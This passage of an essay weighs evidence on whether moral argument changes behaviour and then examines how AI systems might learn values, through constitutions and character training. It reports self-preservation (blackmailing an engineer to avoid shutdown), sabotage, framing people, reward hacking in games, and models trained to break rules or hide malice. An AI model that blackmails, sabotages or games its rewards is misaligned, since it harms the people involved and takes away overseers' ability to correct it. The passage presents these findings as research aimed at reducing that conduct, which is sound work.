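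The best-known recent review of this research, Green, Smith and Mathur's *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), is discouraging. It combined 41 randomised trials with about 87,000 participants. The overall effect was a standardised mean difference of 0.07, meaning that the gap between the treated and untreated groups' averages was 0.07 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If people's meat-eating follows the usual bell curve, a typical person in the treated group would eat less meat than about 53% of the untreated group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Appeals to animal welfare had an effect of 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the overall effect to 0.01.

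The review includes neither of the Riverside studies. The change in purchases in the first study converts to roughly 0.15 on the same scale, which is larger than the average but still small. The difference may be due to chance or to the weaker design. Or an hour spent discussing an argument may have more effect than the leaflets and videos in many of the trials, though nobody has compared them directly.

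In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Jan (2025) praises the review's open data but objects that Green and colleagues guessed many effect sizes, left out small studies unnecessarily and did not seriously assess the trials' risk of bias. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that fell short of their standards, the combined effect rose to 0.2, which they take as a sign that weaker methods produce larger effects.

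*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) adds little to the case that moral argument changes behaviour. In its first study, 39 people in Edinburgh received a café voucher after watching a video. Of those who watched one on the environmental impact of meat, 73% chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of those who watched one about renewable energy. In the second study, of 102 Cambridge students, about 20% of those who saw a video on either the environment or the ethics of farming ordered a vegan dinner, compared with none of the 20 in the comparison group. The ethics video alone had no statistically significant effect. The researchers measured only one meal per person and did not register their predictions in advance, and the organisation that made the videos funded the research.

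### Arguments for giving, and people who know the arguments

The comparison group in the first Riverside study read Singer's argument that people should give to effective charities instead of buying luxuries. The argument seems not to have persuaded them. They rated their agreement with a statement that they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Their average was −0.33, compared with 0.04 for the students who had discussed meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the charity group may have resented the challenge, or may have understood better how much they would have to give up (Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury).

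Shorter arguments have sometimes done better. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Matthew Lindauer, Marcus Mayorga, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Singer's pond argument which added that we may favour nearby victims only because of how our feelings evolved. People who read it donated more than people who read no appeal. An emotional appeal with a picture of a single child in need also increased donations, with no significant difference between the two appeals. Combining them did not work significantly better than using one.

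Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Chris McVey had tried and failed to write an argument that increased donations, so they held a public contest with the psychologist Fiery Cushman to find one. The winning entry, by Lindauer and Singer, describes trachoma, an infection that can blind people who caught it as children, and explains how cheaply doctors can treat it. Its readers gave away about 50% more of a possible bonus payment than people who read something unrelated. The result shows that a written argument can get people to give, at least when they decide straight after reading it, but nobody checked whether the donors gave again.

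If moral arguments had a large and lasting effect on conduct, we might expect to see it in professional ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other subjects. But the ethicists were not detectably less likely to say they had eaten meat at their last evening meal. In a series of studies, the two researchers also examined voting, organ donation, replies to students' emails and missing library books, and found that ethicists behaved no better overall than their colleagues.

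Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists both disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Surveys like these cannot show how ethicists would have behaved if they had studied another subject. Perhaps people take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well. But the results are evidence against the idea that expertise in moral argument makes people much better. A follower of Murdoch would expect this. A philosopher with a reasons-based view can answer that the ethicists know eating meat is wrong and do it anyway, so they lack willpower or motivation rather than knowledge.

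### Conversations on the doorstep

The best evidence about personal exchange came out of a scandal over a 2014 study in *Science*, which claimed that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' views on same-sex marriage for many months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students in political science, noticed irregularities in the data while planning a similar study, and *Science* retracted the paper.

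*Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) describes an experiment in Miami in which 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters at their doors for about ten minutes each. The canvassers talked to some voters about recycling. They asked the others for their views on transgender people, invited them to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a similarity with what transgender people go through. Voters then answered surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. Those who had talked about transgender people became more positive towards them, and the difference lasted at least three months. It was larger than the average fall in hostility to gay people in the United States between 1998 and 2012. These voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against the law.

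The canvassers did several things at once, so this experiment can't show which of them mattered. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three further experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, canvassers talked to some voters about unauthorised immigrants using only arguments. With other voters they had the same conversation, but also listened without judging and exchanged stories about their own lives and the lives of immigrants they knew. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two experiments, one of them by telephone, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

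This is the most direct test so far of whether arguments work less well than something more personal, and in this experiment they did. But the successful conversations contained both arguments and stories, so the experiment shows that adding stories helped, not whether stories would have worked without arguments. The effect was about as small as the average effect in the trials on meat.

In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman looked more closely at the stories and found the clearest support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the group. If they are right, Miami voters may have changed less because they remembered being judged themselves than because they learned something about other people's lives. This fits Murdoch's belief that we do better to look at another person than to examine ourselves. It also fits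 a reasons-based view, because a story about a neighbour who cannot visit his dying mother for fear of deportation contains a fact that counts as a reason and that the voter may not have known.

### Meditation and fiction

In *Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering* (2013), Paul Condon, Gaëlle Desbordes, Willa Miller and David DeSteno tested whether meditation makes people more helpful. Some of their 39 participants took an eight-week course, and the others went on a waiting list. Afterwards each participant came to the laboratory and took the last free chair in a waiting room. An actor then came in on crutches, wincing, while two other actors sat in the other chairs and ignored her. Half of the meditators gave up their seat, but only 16% of the people on the waiting list did. The result was the same whether the course focused on compassion or on mindfulness, the practice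 of observing one's own experience calmly.

Few people who stayed seated can have believed that people on crutches should stand, so the course probably did not teach anyone a new moral principle. It may have made the meditators quicker to notice the woman's pain, more moved by it, or less worried about acting differently from the others in the room. The first two would be changes of outlook in a modest sense, and the third would be a gain in confidence.

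With so few participants, the percentages would have changed a good deal if two or three people had decided differently. Daniel Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015) repeated the test with people who had used a meditation app for three weeks. Of these, 37% gave up their seat, compared with 14% of people who had used an app for training cognitive skills. The second group is a better comparison than people on a waiting list, because both groups had spent time on a programme they might expect to improve them.

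*The Limited Prosocial Effects of Meditation* (Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil, 2018) combined randomised trials with healthy adults and found a moderate overall benefit, but much of it depended on the trials' design. Meditation increased compassion and empathy but had no effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection with others. Compassion increased only in trials where the comparison group did nothing, and only where the meditation teacher had co-written the study. An enthusiastic teacher may inspire participants, or may show them what the researchers hope to find. The trials also mostly tested beginners over a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about the lifelong training that Śāntideva had in mind.

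Research on reading fiction had a similar history. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, by David Kidd and Emanuele Castano (2013), reported five experiments in which people read a few pages of literary fiction, popular fiction or non-fiction, or read nothing. Those who read literary fiction did better on tests such as judging what someone feels from a photograph of their eyes. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) could not repeat the result with 792 participants, and neither could a large project that replicated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A review of 14 experiments by David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) still found that reading fiction had a small benefit for people's understanding of others, of about 0.15 standard deviations.

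Even if this benefit is real, the tests measure how well people recognise feelings, not whether they care about them. Murdoch's manipulator Julius King would probably do very well on such tests. Reading a few pages in a laboratory is also a poor substitute for spending a month with a long novel, which may be why the effects are so hard to find.

### What exactly did the work?

These experiments can't be used to rank argument, conversation and practice by their effects, because they measured different outcomes and involved different people. The outcomes included lunches, donations, survey answers and seats given up to a stranger. In the second Riverside study, more than a third of the students already thought eating factory-farmed meat was wrong before the course dealt with it, whereas the canvassers knocked on the doors of voters who had not asked to discuss anything.

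A deeper problem is that none of the methods separates argument from vivid description. Singer's pond argument describes a drowning child, and the winning entry in the charity contest describes children going blind. Rachels has to tell his readers how farm animals live before he can argue that a meal doesn't justify treating them that way. If readers change their minds, a philosopher with a reasons-based view can say the argument persuaded them, and a follower of Murdoch can say they changed because they pictured the animal. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked teachers to leave out the film and keep the discussion fairly unemotional, but that removes only some of the vividness.

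Other people in the room matter too. In the same study, all the students read the same argument, but the share who took the pledge ranged from 5% to 79% between classes. One assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced they would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Students were also more likely to pledge if their assistant had told them he or she was a vegetarian (31%) rather than a meat-eater (20%).

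A better test would give two groups the same facts and the same argument, but ask only one group to spend time paying attention to a particular person or animal. Kalla and Broockman's experiment on immigration comes closest, although its stories also gave voters new information. Researchers would also need to measure more than agreement with a conclusion. For example, they could ask both groups to describe a farm they had just visited and see whether one group mentioned things the other had missed.

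## Could an AI system find moral truth by reasoning alone?

People who read moral arguments in experiments bring their memories, sympathies and upbringing to them, so these experiments can't show what reasoning would achieve without those influences. An AI system might one day reason better than any person and have no feelings. Some people hope that such a system would discover moral truths by itself, as it might discover theorems. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls one version of this hope "natural alignment", in which an AI system's values would agree with human ones because the system had discovered the same moral values as people. Sekatskaya considers this possible, but not if developers rely on force, because a system that can act for itself won't willingly keep norms that people have used to suppress its autonomy.

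The hope is that the system would find out what is right and then do it. A well-known thesis about intelligence and goals casts doubt on whether it would do what is right, and the debate over that thesis also bears on what such a system could know.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

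Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system better than humans at every kind of thinking would also be better at moral thinking. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and it should realise that making paperclips is not worth the consequences. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He cites psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020) describes how people develop moral competence through experience from an early age. If machines learn in a similar way, they may not become very intelligent without also becoming morally sensitive.

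In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to act on these answers. It could reconsider its goal, but changing it would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

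This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, but less clearly an answer to Railton, because being "responsive" to someone's distress may include being moved by it, as it does for McDowell's kind person. Railton would then be denying that the ability and the motivation can be separated. His evidence from psychopaths doesn't prove this, though, and he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

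People sometimes revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems too narrow. A hunger striker still wants to eat, but she acts for a cause she may have adopted only last year. Dung's other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, is more plausible.

His defence relies on the premise that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves goals the system already has. Williams made a similar claim about people, but his idea of deliberation included much more than finding means to ends. If a system can deliberate in this broad sense and has many loosely defined goals, it might reason its way to better ones. The paperclip maximiser can't, because it has only a single, precise goal to reason from. It is much like the cruel husband, who lacks any relevant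 motivation.

Dung also argues from how developers build AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they can specify almost any reward and adjust the system to collect more of it. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, there would be some limits on the goals a system with such broad ability could have.

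Olle Häggström offers another argument that intelligence could lead to good conduct. If there are objective moral truths, if they are knowable, and if anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it. The assumption about motivation is a strong form of *moral internalism*, a view about moral judgements that is distinct from Williams's view about reasons. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers may accept the whole argument than these figures suggest.

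Dung answers Häggström with the example of an amoralist, who might be a professor of moral philosophy with no inclination to behave well. Internalists accept that such people exist but say that when the professor tells a class "I ought to give more to charity", he isn't making a genuine moral judgement. In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and go on turning people into paperclips. Internalism implies only that it didn't mean what it said, and he remarks that this is not comforting.

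Dung focuses on danger and doesn't discuss what his answer implies about moral knowledge. If strong internalism is true, a system that is indifferent to morality can't make moral judgements, so it can't have moral knowledge, however good its answers are. Whether a system had moral knowledge would then depend on what it cared about. On the transformation conception, something similar is true of people. If internalism is false, the system could know that killing is wrong and kill anyway.

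Häggström's argument also assumes that a superintelligence would know every knowable moral truth. Dung doesn't challenge this assumption, but a defender of the transformation conception would, because some moral truths may be knowable only to those with the right outlook, which intelligence may not provide.

### Where would the premises come from?

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about knowledge, giving a personal estimate of "maybe 60% odds" that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that progress could be fast once the systems are good enough, because philosophers don't need laboratories. The essay also argues that a machine could plausibly mimic whatever lets people know things they can't directly verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom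 two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution gave people this ability while selecting only for reproduction, whereas developers can aim at philosophical ability directly.

That may be true, but it doesn't show that reasoning alone would be enough. If compassion is part of what lets people know that cruelty is wrong, a machine would have to mimic compassion as well. The argument supports the claim that some AI system could find moral truth, but it doesn't establish what that system would have to be like.

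Even on a reasons-based view, a system needs good premises. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, and that a system that started in the wrong place could stay in error. Smith's two excellent philosophers, who reasoned well and ended up with rival moral theories, illustrate the same problem, and a faster reasoner might only reach one of those theories sooner.

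Checking an AI system's moral answers would be as hard as checking a human moral adviser's record. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that there is no commonly accepted way to measure how ethical an AI system is.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for getting round this. In one, human philosophers would grade AI systems, since people can often recognise better philosophy than they could produce. Developers would use the grades to improve the systems, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill in reasoning, not agreement with their own conclusions. If several lines of systems developed this way converged on an answer, that would be evidence for it.

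Convergence among AI systems is good evidence only if they did not all get the answer from the same source. Ten systems that learned from the same books, and from graders with the same training, might agree because they share a mistake. Each generation of systems would also have learned to satisfy the one before. Bentham's Bulldog mentions a different danger, that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the systems would not converge on a single view.

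The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways. For example, some would put more weight on intuitions and others on simple theories. People would test them all in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the most successful ones on questions whose answers can't be checked.

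The plan could expose a system that reasons badly about everything, but it is less useful if two systems differ only in their moral starting points. Suppose one treats a stranger's pain as a reason to help and the other doesn't. Both could predict elections and prove theorems equally well, so the test wouldn't favour either. Bentham's Bulldog raises the general worry that some moral answers may depend on having the right intuitions, and replies that training might produce accurate intuitions too, since a superintelligence would presumably lack human biases such as ignoring the scale of a problem. But a system could lack that bias and count victims correctly without any view about whether they matter.

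### If reasoning needs an outlook

Dung and Bentham's Bulldog don't discuss the transformation conception, but its consequences for AI depend on how strong a version one accepts. If *all* moral truth requires a changed outlook, a system without that outlook could argue flawlessly and still miss every moral truth, like the prisoners in Plato's cave who are expert at predicting the next shadow. The comparison suits language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text. It is slightly unfair, though, because some of the people who wrote the training texts may have had the changed outlook.

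A language model might therefore learn moral truths from other people's testimony, as Eleanor does. Bentham's Bulldog notes that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad, and expects future ones to be able to mirror the judgements of reflective people. But a system that only mirrors people can't correct an error they all share. One that learned ethics in 1750 from John Newton and his friends would have found nothing wrong with the slave trade.

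If only *some* moral truths require a changed outlook, the system could work out that a firm should pay women and men equally for the same work, but might not be able to tell whether D was vulgar or spontaneous. This version threatens the hopes of Bentham's Bulldog less than it might seem. A companion essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), gives particular weight to questions about future populations. On one theory, a population's value depends only on its total welfare. On another, an extra happy life adds value only if its welfare is above a certain level. A future that is ideal by the first theory may be bad by the second. Looking lovingly at a particular person can't do much to decide between these theories, because the people in question don't exist yet.

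If a changed outlook is helpful but not necessary, a system without one would be slower or less reliable, and might make up for this by reasoning faster and for longer. It might even have an advantage, since it would not have to overcome M's jealousy over her son. But it could still misjudge D. A model that has learned from snobbish writers may call her "common" even though it has no ego to protect.

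### Loving attention in a transformer

We can fairly easily imagine a machine gaining new concepts and new habits of noticing. A system that had always summarised tenants' complaints by the money at stake might start to pick out signs of fear, and sort the complaints using a concept new to it, such as "intimidation". Its later answers would change even if it had no feelings.

In *Morality in AI*, Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) propose building Murdoch's loving attention into transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers already have a component called attention, but it shares only its name with Murdoch's concept. The network represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. To process "D interrupted because she was excited", it calculates how relevant "D" is to "she" and uses this score to set how much information from "D" to add to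 the numbers for "she". Bombaerts and colleagues stress that this is matrix multiplication and has nothing to do with consciousness.

They still see a similarity, because both kinds of attention select only some things for further processing. But M was selective in her snobbery too, since she noticed D's accent and overlooked D's good heart. M's second look was attention in Murdoch's sense because it was just and loving, and nothing in the calculation corresponds to that.

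The most concrete part of the proposal uses the lists of numbers, which are called embeddings. Subtracting one word's embedding from another's gives the direction from the first word to the second. Bombaerts and colleagues suggest doing this with M's words for D:

- "gay" − "noisy"
- "refreshingly simple" − "vulgar"
- "spontaneous" − "undignified"
- "delightfully youthful" − "tiresome juvenile"

The average of these four differences is a "loving attention vector". Adding it to a person's embedding is supposed to give a representation of that person as loving attention would reveal them.

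The problem with this arithmetic is that the vector is the same whoever the person is, so the calculation would move D, a saint and a charming bully alike towards kinder words. M's new words had value because she found them by looking at D, and the vector copies her conclusions without the looking. Bombaerts and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They concede that their proposal might turn a moral practice into an adjustment of style, and they ask what a loving response to a violent dictator would be. They also describe the proposal as theoretical and untested, and accept that attention in Murdoch's sense involves a personal transformation that systems without consciousness and lived experience can't straightforwardly replicate.

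They mention other methods, such as rewarding a model for generous interpretations over self-centred ones. Rewarding accuracy about individuals might be better. Researchers could give a model a long record of someone's behaviour and reward it for finding important things that a hostile summary had left out, flattering or not. This would be closer to what M did, although people would still have to judge what counted as important.

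### Emotion without character

There is more dispute over whether a machine could respond with anything like compassion. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses a preprint on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts in the model, and altering these changed how often it used blackmail or flattery. Zare argues that this is not evidence of feeling or character, since a model can also represent the fear felt by someone in a story.

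Zare thinks a system would need three more things to have character in Aristotle's sense, meaning a stable disposition to feel and act in certain ways. First, it would need something at stake in its own continued operation. A system can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, but it can't ignore an empty battery. Second, it would need a past that changes how it evaluates things now, rather than a log that it can look up. An AI model can write a warm letter of thanks, but it generally lacks a continuing sense of obligation to someone who once helped it. Third, it would need a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values.

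Zare doesn't claim that these conditions would make a system good, and warns that a system that tries to preserve itself could be dangerous. It is also unclear whether moral knowledge requires all three. A system without a battery could presumably still notice that a joke had embarrassed someone. Zare's account of practical wisdom bears more directly on knowledge. Two agents may have the same policy for acting on a description of a situation, but one may describe the situation more accurately. When their mistakes happen to lead to the same action, nobody can tell the difference from their behaviour. M's case is similar, although Zare doesn't mention it, because M treated D just as well before her view changed as afterwards.

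This account includes no standard for judging which descriptions are accurate or which feelings are appropriate. Zare accepts that someone has to supply that standard by making a moral judgement. Developers who tried to give a machine a better outlook would therefore need, as converts do, some way to tell improvement from corruption.

Perhaps no set of functions is enough, and a system must feel. On Marshall's view, only an experience that is itself unpleasant can put someone in touch with another's pain, so a system without experiences would always miss something. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if moral reflection requires consciousness, people should build conscious AI systems to do it. But if a system had to suffer to understand why suffering is bad, its makers would have to cause suffering to find out what was right, and they would already need some moral knowledge to decide whether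 they were allowed to.

### Taking a machine's word for it

In the companion essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values through moral reflection. Before then, there should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and they should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons and have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company. They should also be willing to hold moral views that people don't hold.

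Suppose an AI system concludes that we ought to fill distant planets with vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people would probably not do this even if they learned it was right, and sees this as a reason to let AI systems decide. But people might refuse because they thought the system was wrong, and it matters whether they could find out if it was.

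On a reasons-based view, people could ask the machine for its argument and look for a bad premise, though the argument might be too long or difficult for anyone to follow. On the transformation conception, the machine might have the better outlook, and people might be unable to see what it sees. No argument from what they already accept would then be enough to show them the truth. But a machine with a corrupted outlook could make the same claim, so the claim would give them no reason to hand over control. They would do better to ask whether the machine can point to something they would admit they had overlooked.

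## Do language models take up values better from reasons, examples or a described character?

Whether or not a machine could have a moral outlook, language models already answer moral questions, and developers try to influence the answers. Most of what a model can produce about right and wrong comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict the text in a huge collection of human writing. That collection will include both defences of slavery and attacks on it.

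Developers then use *fine-tuning*, which is further training in which they give the model answers to imitate, or score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers also write a *constitution*, a statement of the values and character they want the model to have, and use it to write the examples or decide the scores. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, fine-tuning for stable traits, values and manners uses the same algorithms as other fine-tuning, but with more carefully chosen data.

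Anthropic's *Persona selection model* argues that language models behave in human-like ways by default. On this hypothesis, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly brings out and refines one of them rather than creating a new one.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude on 21 January 2026. Part of the text was already known. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recalls that a user had got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its instructions and that it had apparently absorbed in training.

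Anthropic's constitution for Claude runs to more than 20,000 words. Its primary author, Amanda Askell, told Lawfare that it explains Claude's situation and describes how Anthropic would like Claude to be in the world. Its stated central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" who shows judgement and sensitivity in real decisions, including those where people disagree about what is right. IFIT's *Values in Conflict* (2026), a commentary on training AI models to reduce conflict, quotes another passage, in which Anthropic attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. McDowell would recognise the idea that someone can have sound values and still need judgement to apply them.

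Anthropic also gives reasons for the values it describes, because it expected this to work better than only stating what to do. Some of these explanations may be meant for people. In an article described on the University of Oxford page *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that the constitution's discussion of rules and principles seems to address human readers.

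Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer Claude models broke them much less often than older ones. Newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways, so the constitution may not have caused the improvement. Even if it did, the constitution contains reasons, rules and a description of a character, and researchers would have to vary these separately to learn which of them helped.

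### Good examples and good explanations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault in its earlier models, which sometimes behaved unethically in fictional tests. In these tests, a model works as an assistant at a company and comes across an unethical way to pursue its goals. For example, it learns from emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. Other tests offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically in 22% of these tests on average.

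The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new answers by adding an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, which they deleted before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of answers, but in the new set it explained its ethical obligations at more length. A third set of data contained no temptations for the assistant. In it, a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gave advice.

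| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Unethical behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and explains why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Assistant resists and explains why | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

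The advice is the most interesting case because it resembles the tests least. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the tests brought little improvement outside them. A model that had only memorised "don't blackmail the engineer" would probably not improve in this way.

These results are good evidence that the way an example answer treats a dilemma matters, as well as what the assistant does in the end, but weaker evidence that the *reasons* made the difference. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19%. But rewriting can make an answer more thoughtful, more honest and better organised at once, and Kutasov and colleagues did not separate the effects of these improvements.

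They also found that a change unrelated to reasons helped. In one experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary training conversations and varied the background instructions more. The model never needed the tools, and their descriptions gave it no argument against blackmail, yet its behaviour in the tests improved faster.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories narrate what the character is thinking, and some show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. In one comparison, a large collection of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories aren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the characters' psychological health matters or whether any stories about kind AI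 systems would be enough.

The researchers conclude that the models did not fully take on the new character, since they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the assistant in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Similarly, a student may be able to explain what Kant would say about a lie even though she would say something different herself.

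### Changing the reason and keeping the rules

A cleaner way to test the effect of reasons is to keep the rules the same and change only their justification. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The original model didn't have the last two preferences, so the researchers could use them to see whether the training had worked.

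One constitution gave no reason for the rules. Another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. It said, for instance, that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

All three models learned to choose the right cheeses and American companies. When the researchers asked them to explain their choices, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with the American justification cited American interests. But the three differed little in tests of honesty, harmful behaviour and ability. All three also learned to break some of the rules when the researchers later rewarded them for it, whatever justification they had trained on.

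This conflicts with an earlier finding by Li and colleagues, which Khursheed and colleagues report, that models were less likely to reinterpret their rules as an excuse for breaking them if the training explained the values behind the rules. It conflicts less with the results on Claude, because Kutasov and colleagues compared answers that explained the assistant's ethics with answers that mostly didn't, while Khursheed and colleagues had all their models practise on answers that considered the constitution and varied the justification the constitution gave. Perhaps practice in applying values to a case helps, while the stated justification adds little.

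The American justification is also weak. Most people who value honesty would say that a lie wrongs the person who hears it, whether or not it harms a country's exports. A better reason might have carried over to more situations. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so small differences between the three could also be due to chance.

### Describing a character

A developer can also describe what sort of agent the model is and leave it to work out the details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. For each of eleven characters, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The characters include a humorous one, a loving one and one that hides malice behind helpful advice.

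They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in two stages. In the first, a larger model with the constitution in its instructions answered a set of questions in character. The smaller model answered the same questions in its usual way, and training made the in-character answers more likely and the usual ones less likely. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, then trained on them to fill in details the constitution had left out.

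The researchers measured the result without relying on a model's reports about itself. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and another model judged which trait it had adopted. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits by how often a model chose them. Before training, the average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order. Training on the same description raised it to 0.87, so the three models ended up with similar preferences.

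Maiya and colleagues stress that their method changes how a model answers more than what it says. Several versions of Llama declined to say where to buy steroids, one gently and another with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger. The malicious character is a more serious example, because it shows that developers can use the method to train cruelty as well as kindness.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared a described character with examples more directly. They studied caution with money, which is hardly a moral truth but has a correct answer to check against. They hope that a risk-averse AI system with bad goals would accept a modest payment to cooperate rather than gamble on a rebellion.

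The researchers wanted a precise degree of caution, so they gave a gain of *x* dollars the value −e^(−0.01*x*), which makes each extra dollar add less than the last. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average of e^(−0.01*x*) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.684, and the certain sum with the same value is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. An agent with this attitude should therefore take a certain $40 over the coin flip. But it should still accept good bets, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

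Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve constitutions that described this attitude and used them to train two Qwen and two Gemma models on open-ended decisions. For comparison, they trained other copies on examples in the test's format, such as 1,000 worked answers to multiple-choice gambles. They then changed the test's format, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numbers with words like "unlikely".

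With the best character description, the Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases on average across four of the new formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the copies trained on examples. When no options were listed, the copies trained on examples often kept to the form of their training answers and staked the whole budget on the gamble. On the Gemma models, examples worked as well as the described character or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets. The Qwen figures for the described character come from the best of twelve constitutions, so they probably overstate how well the method works somewhat.

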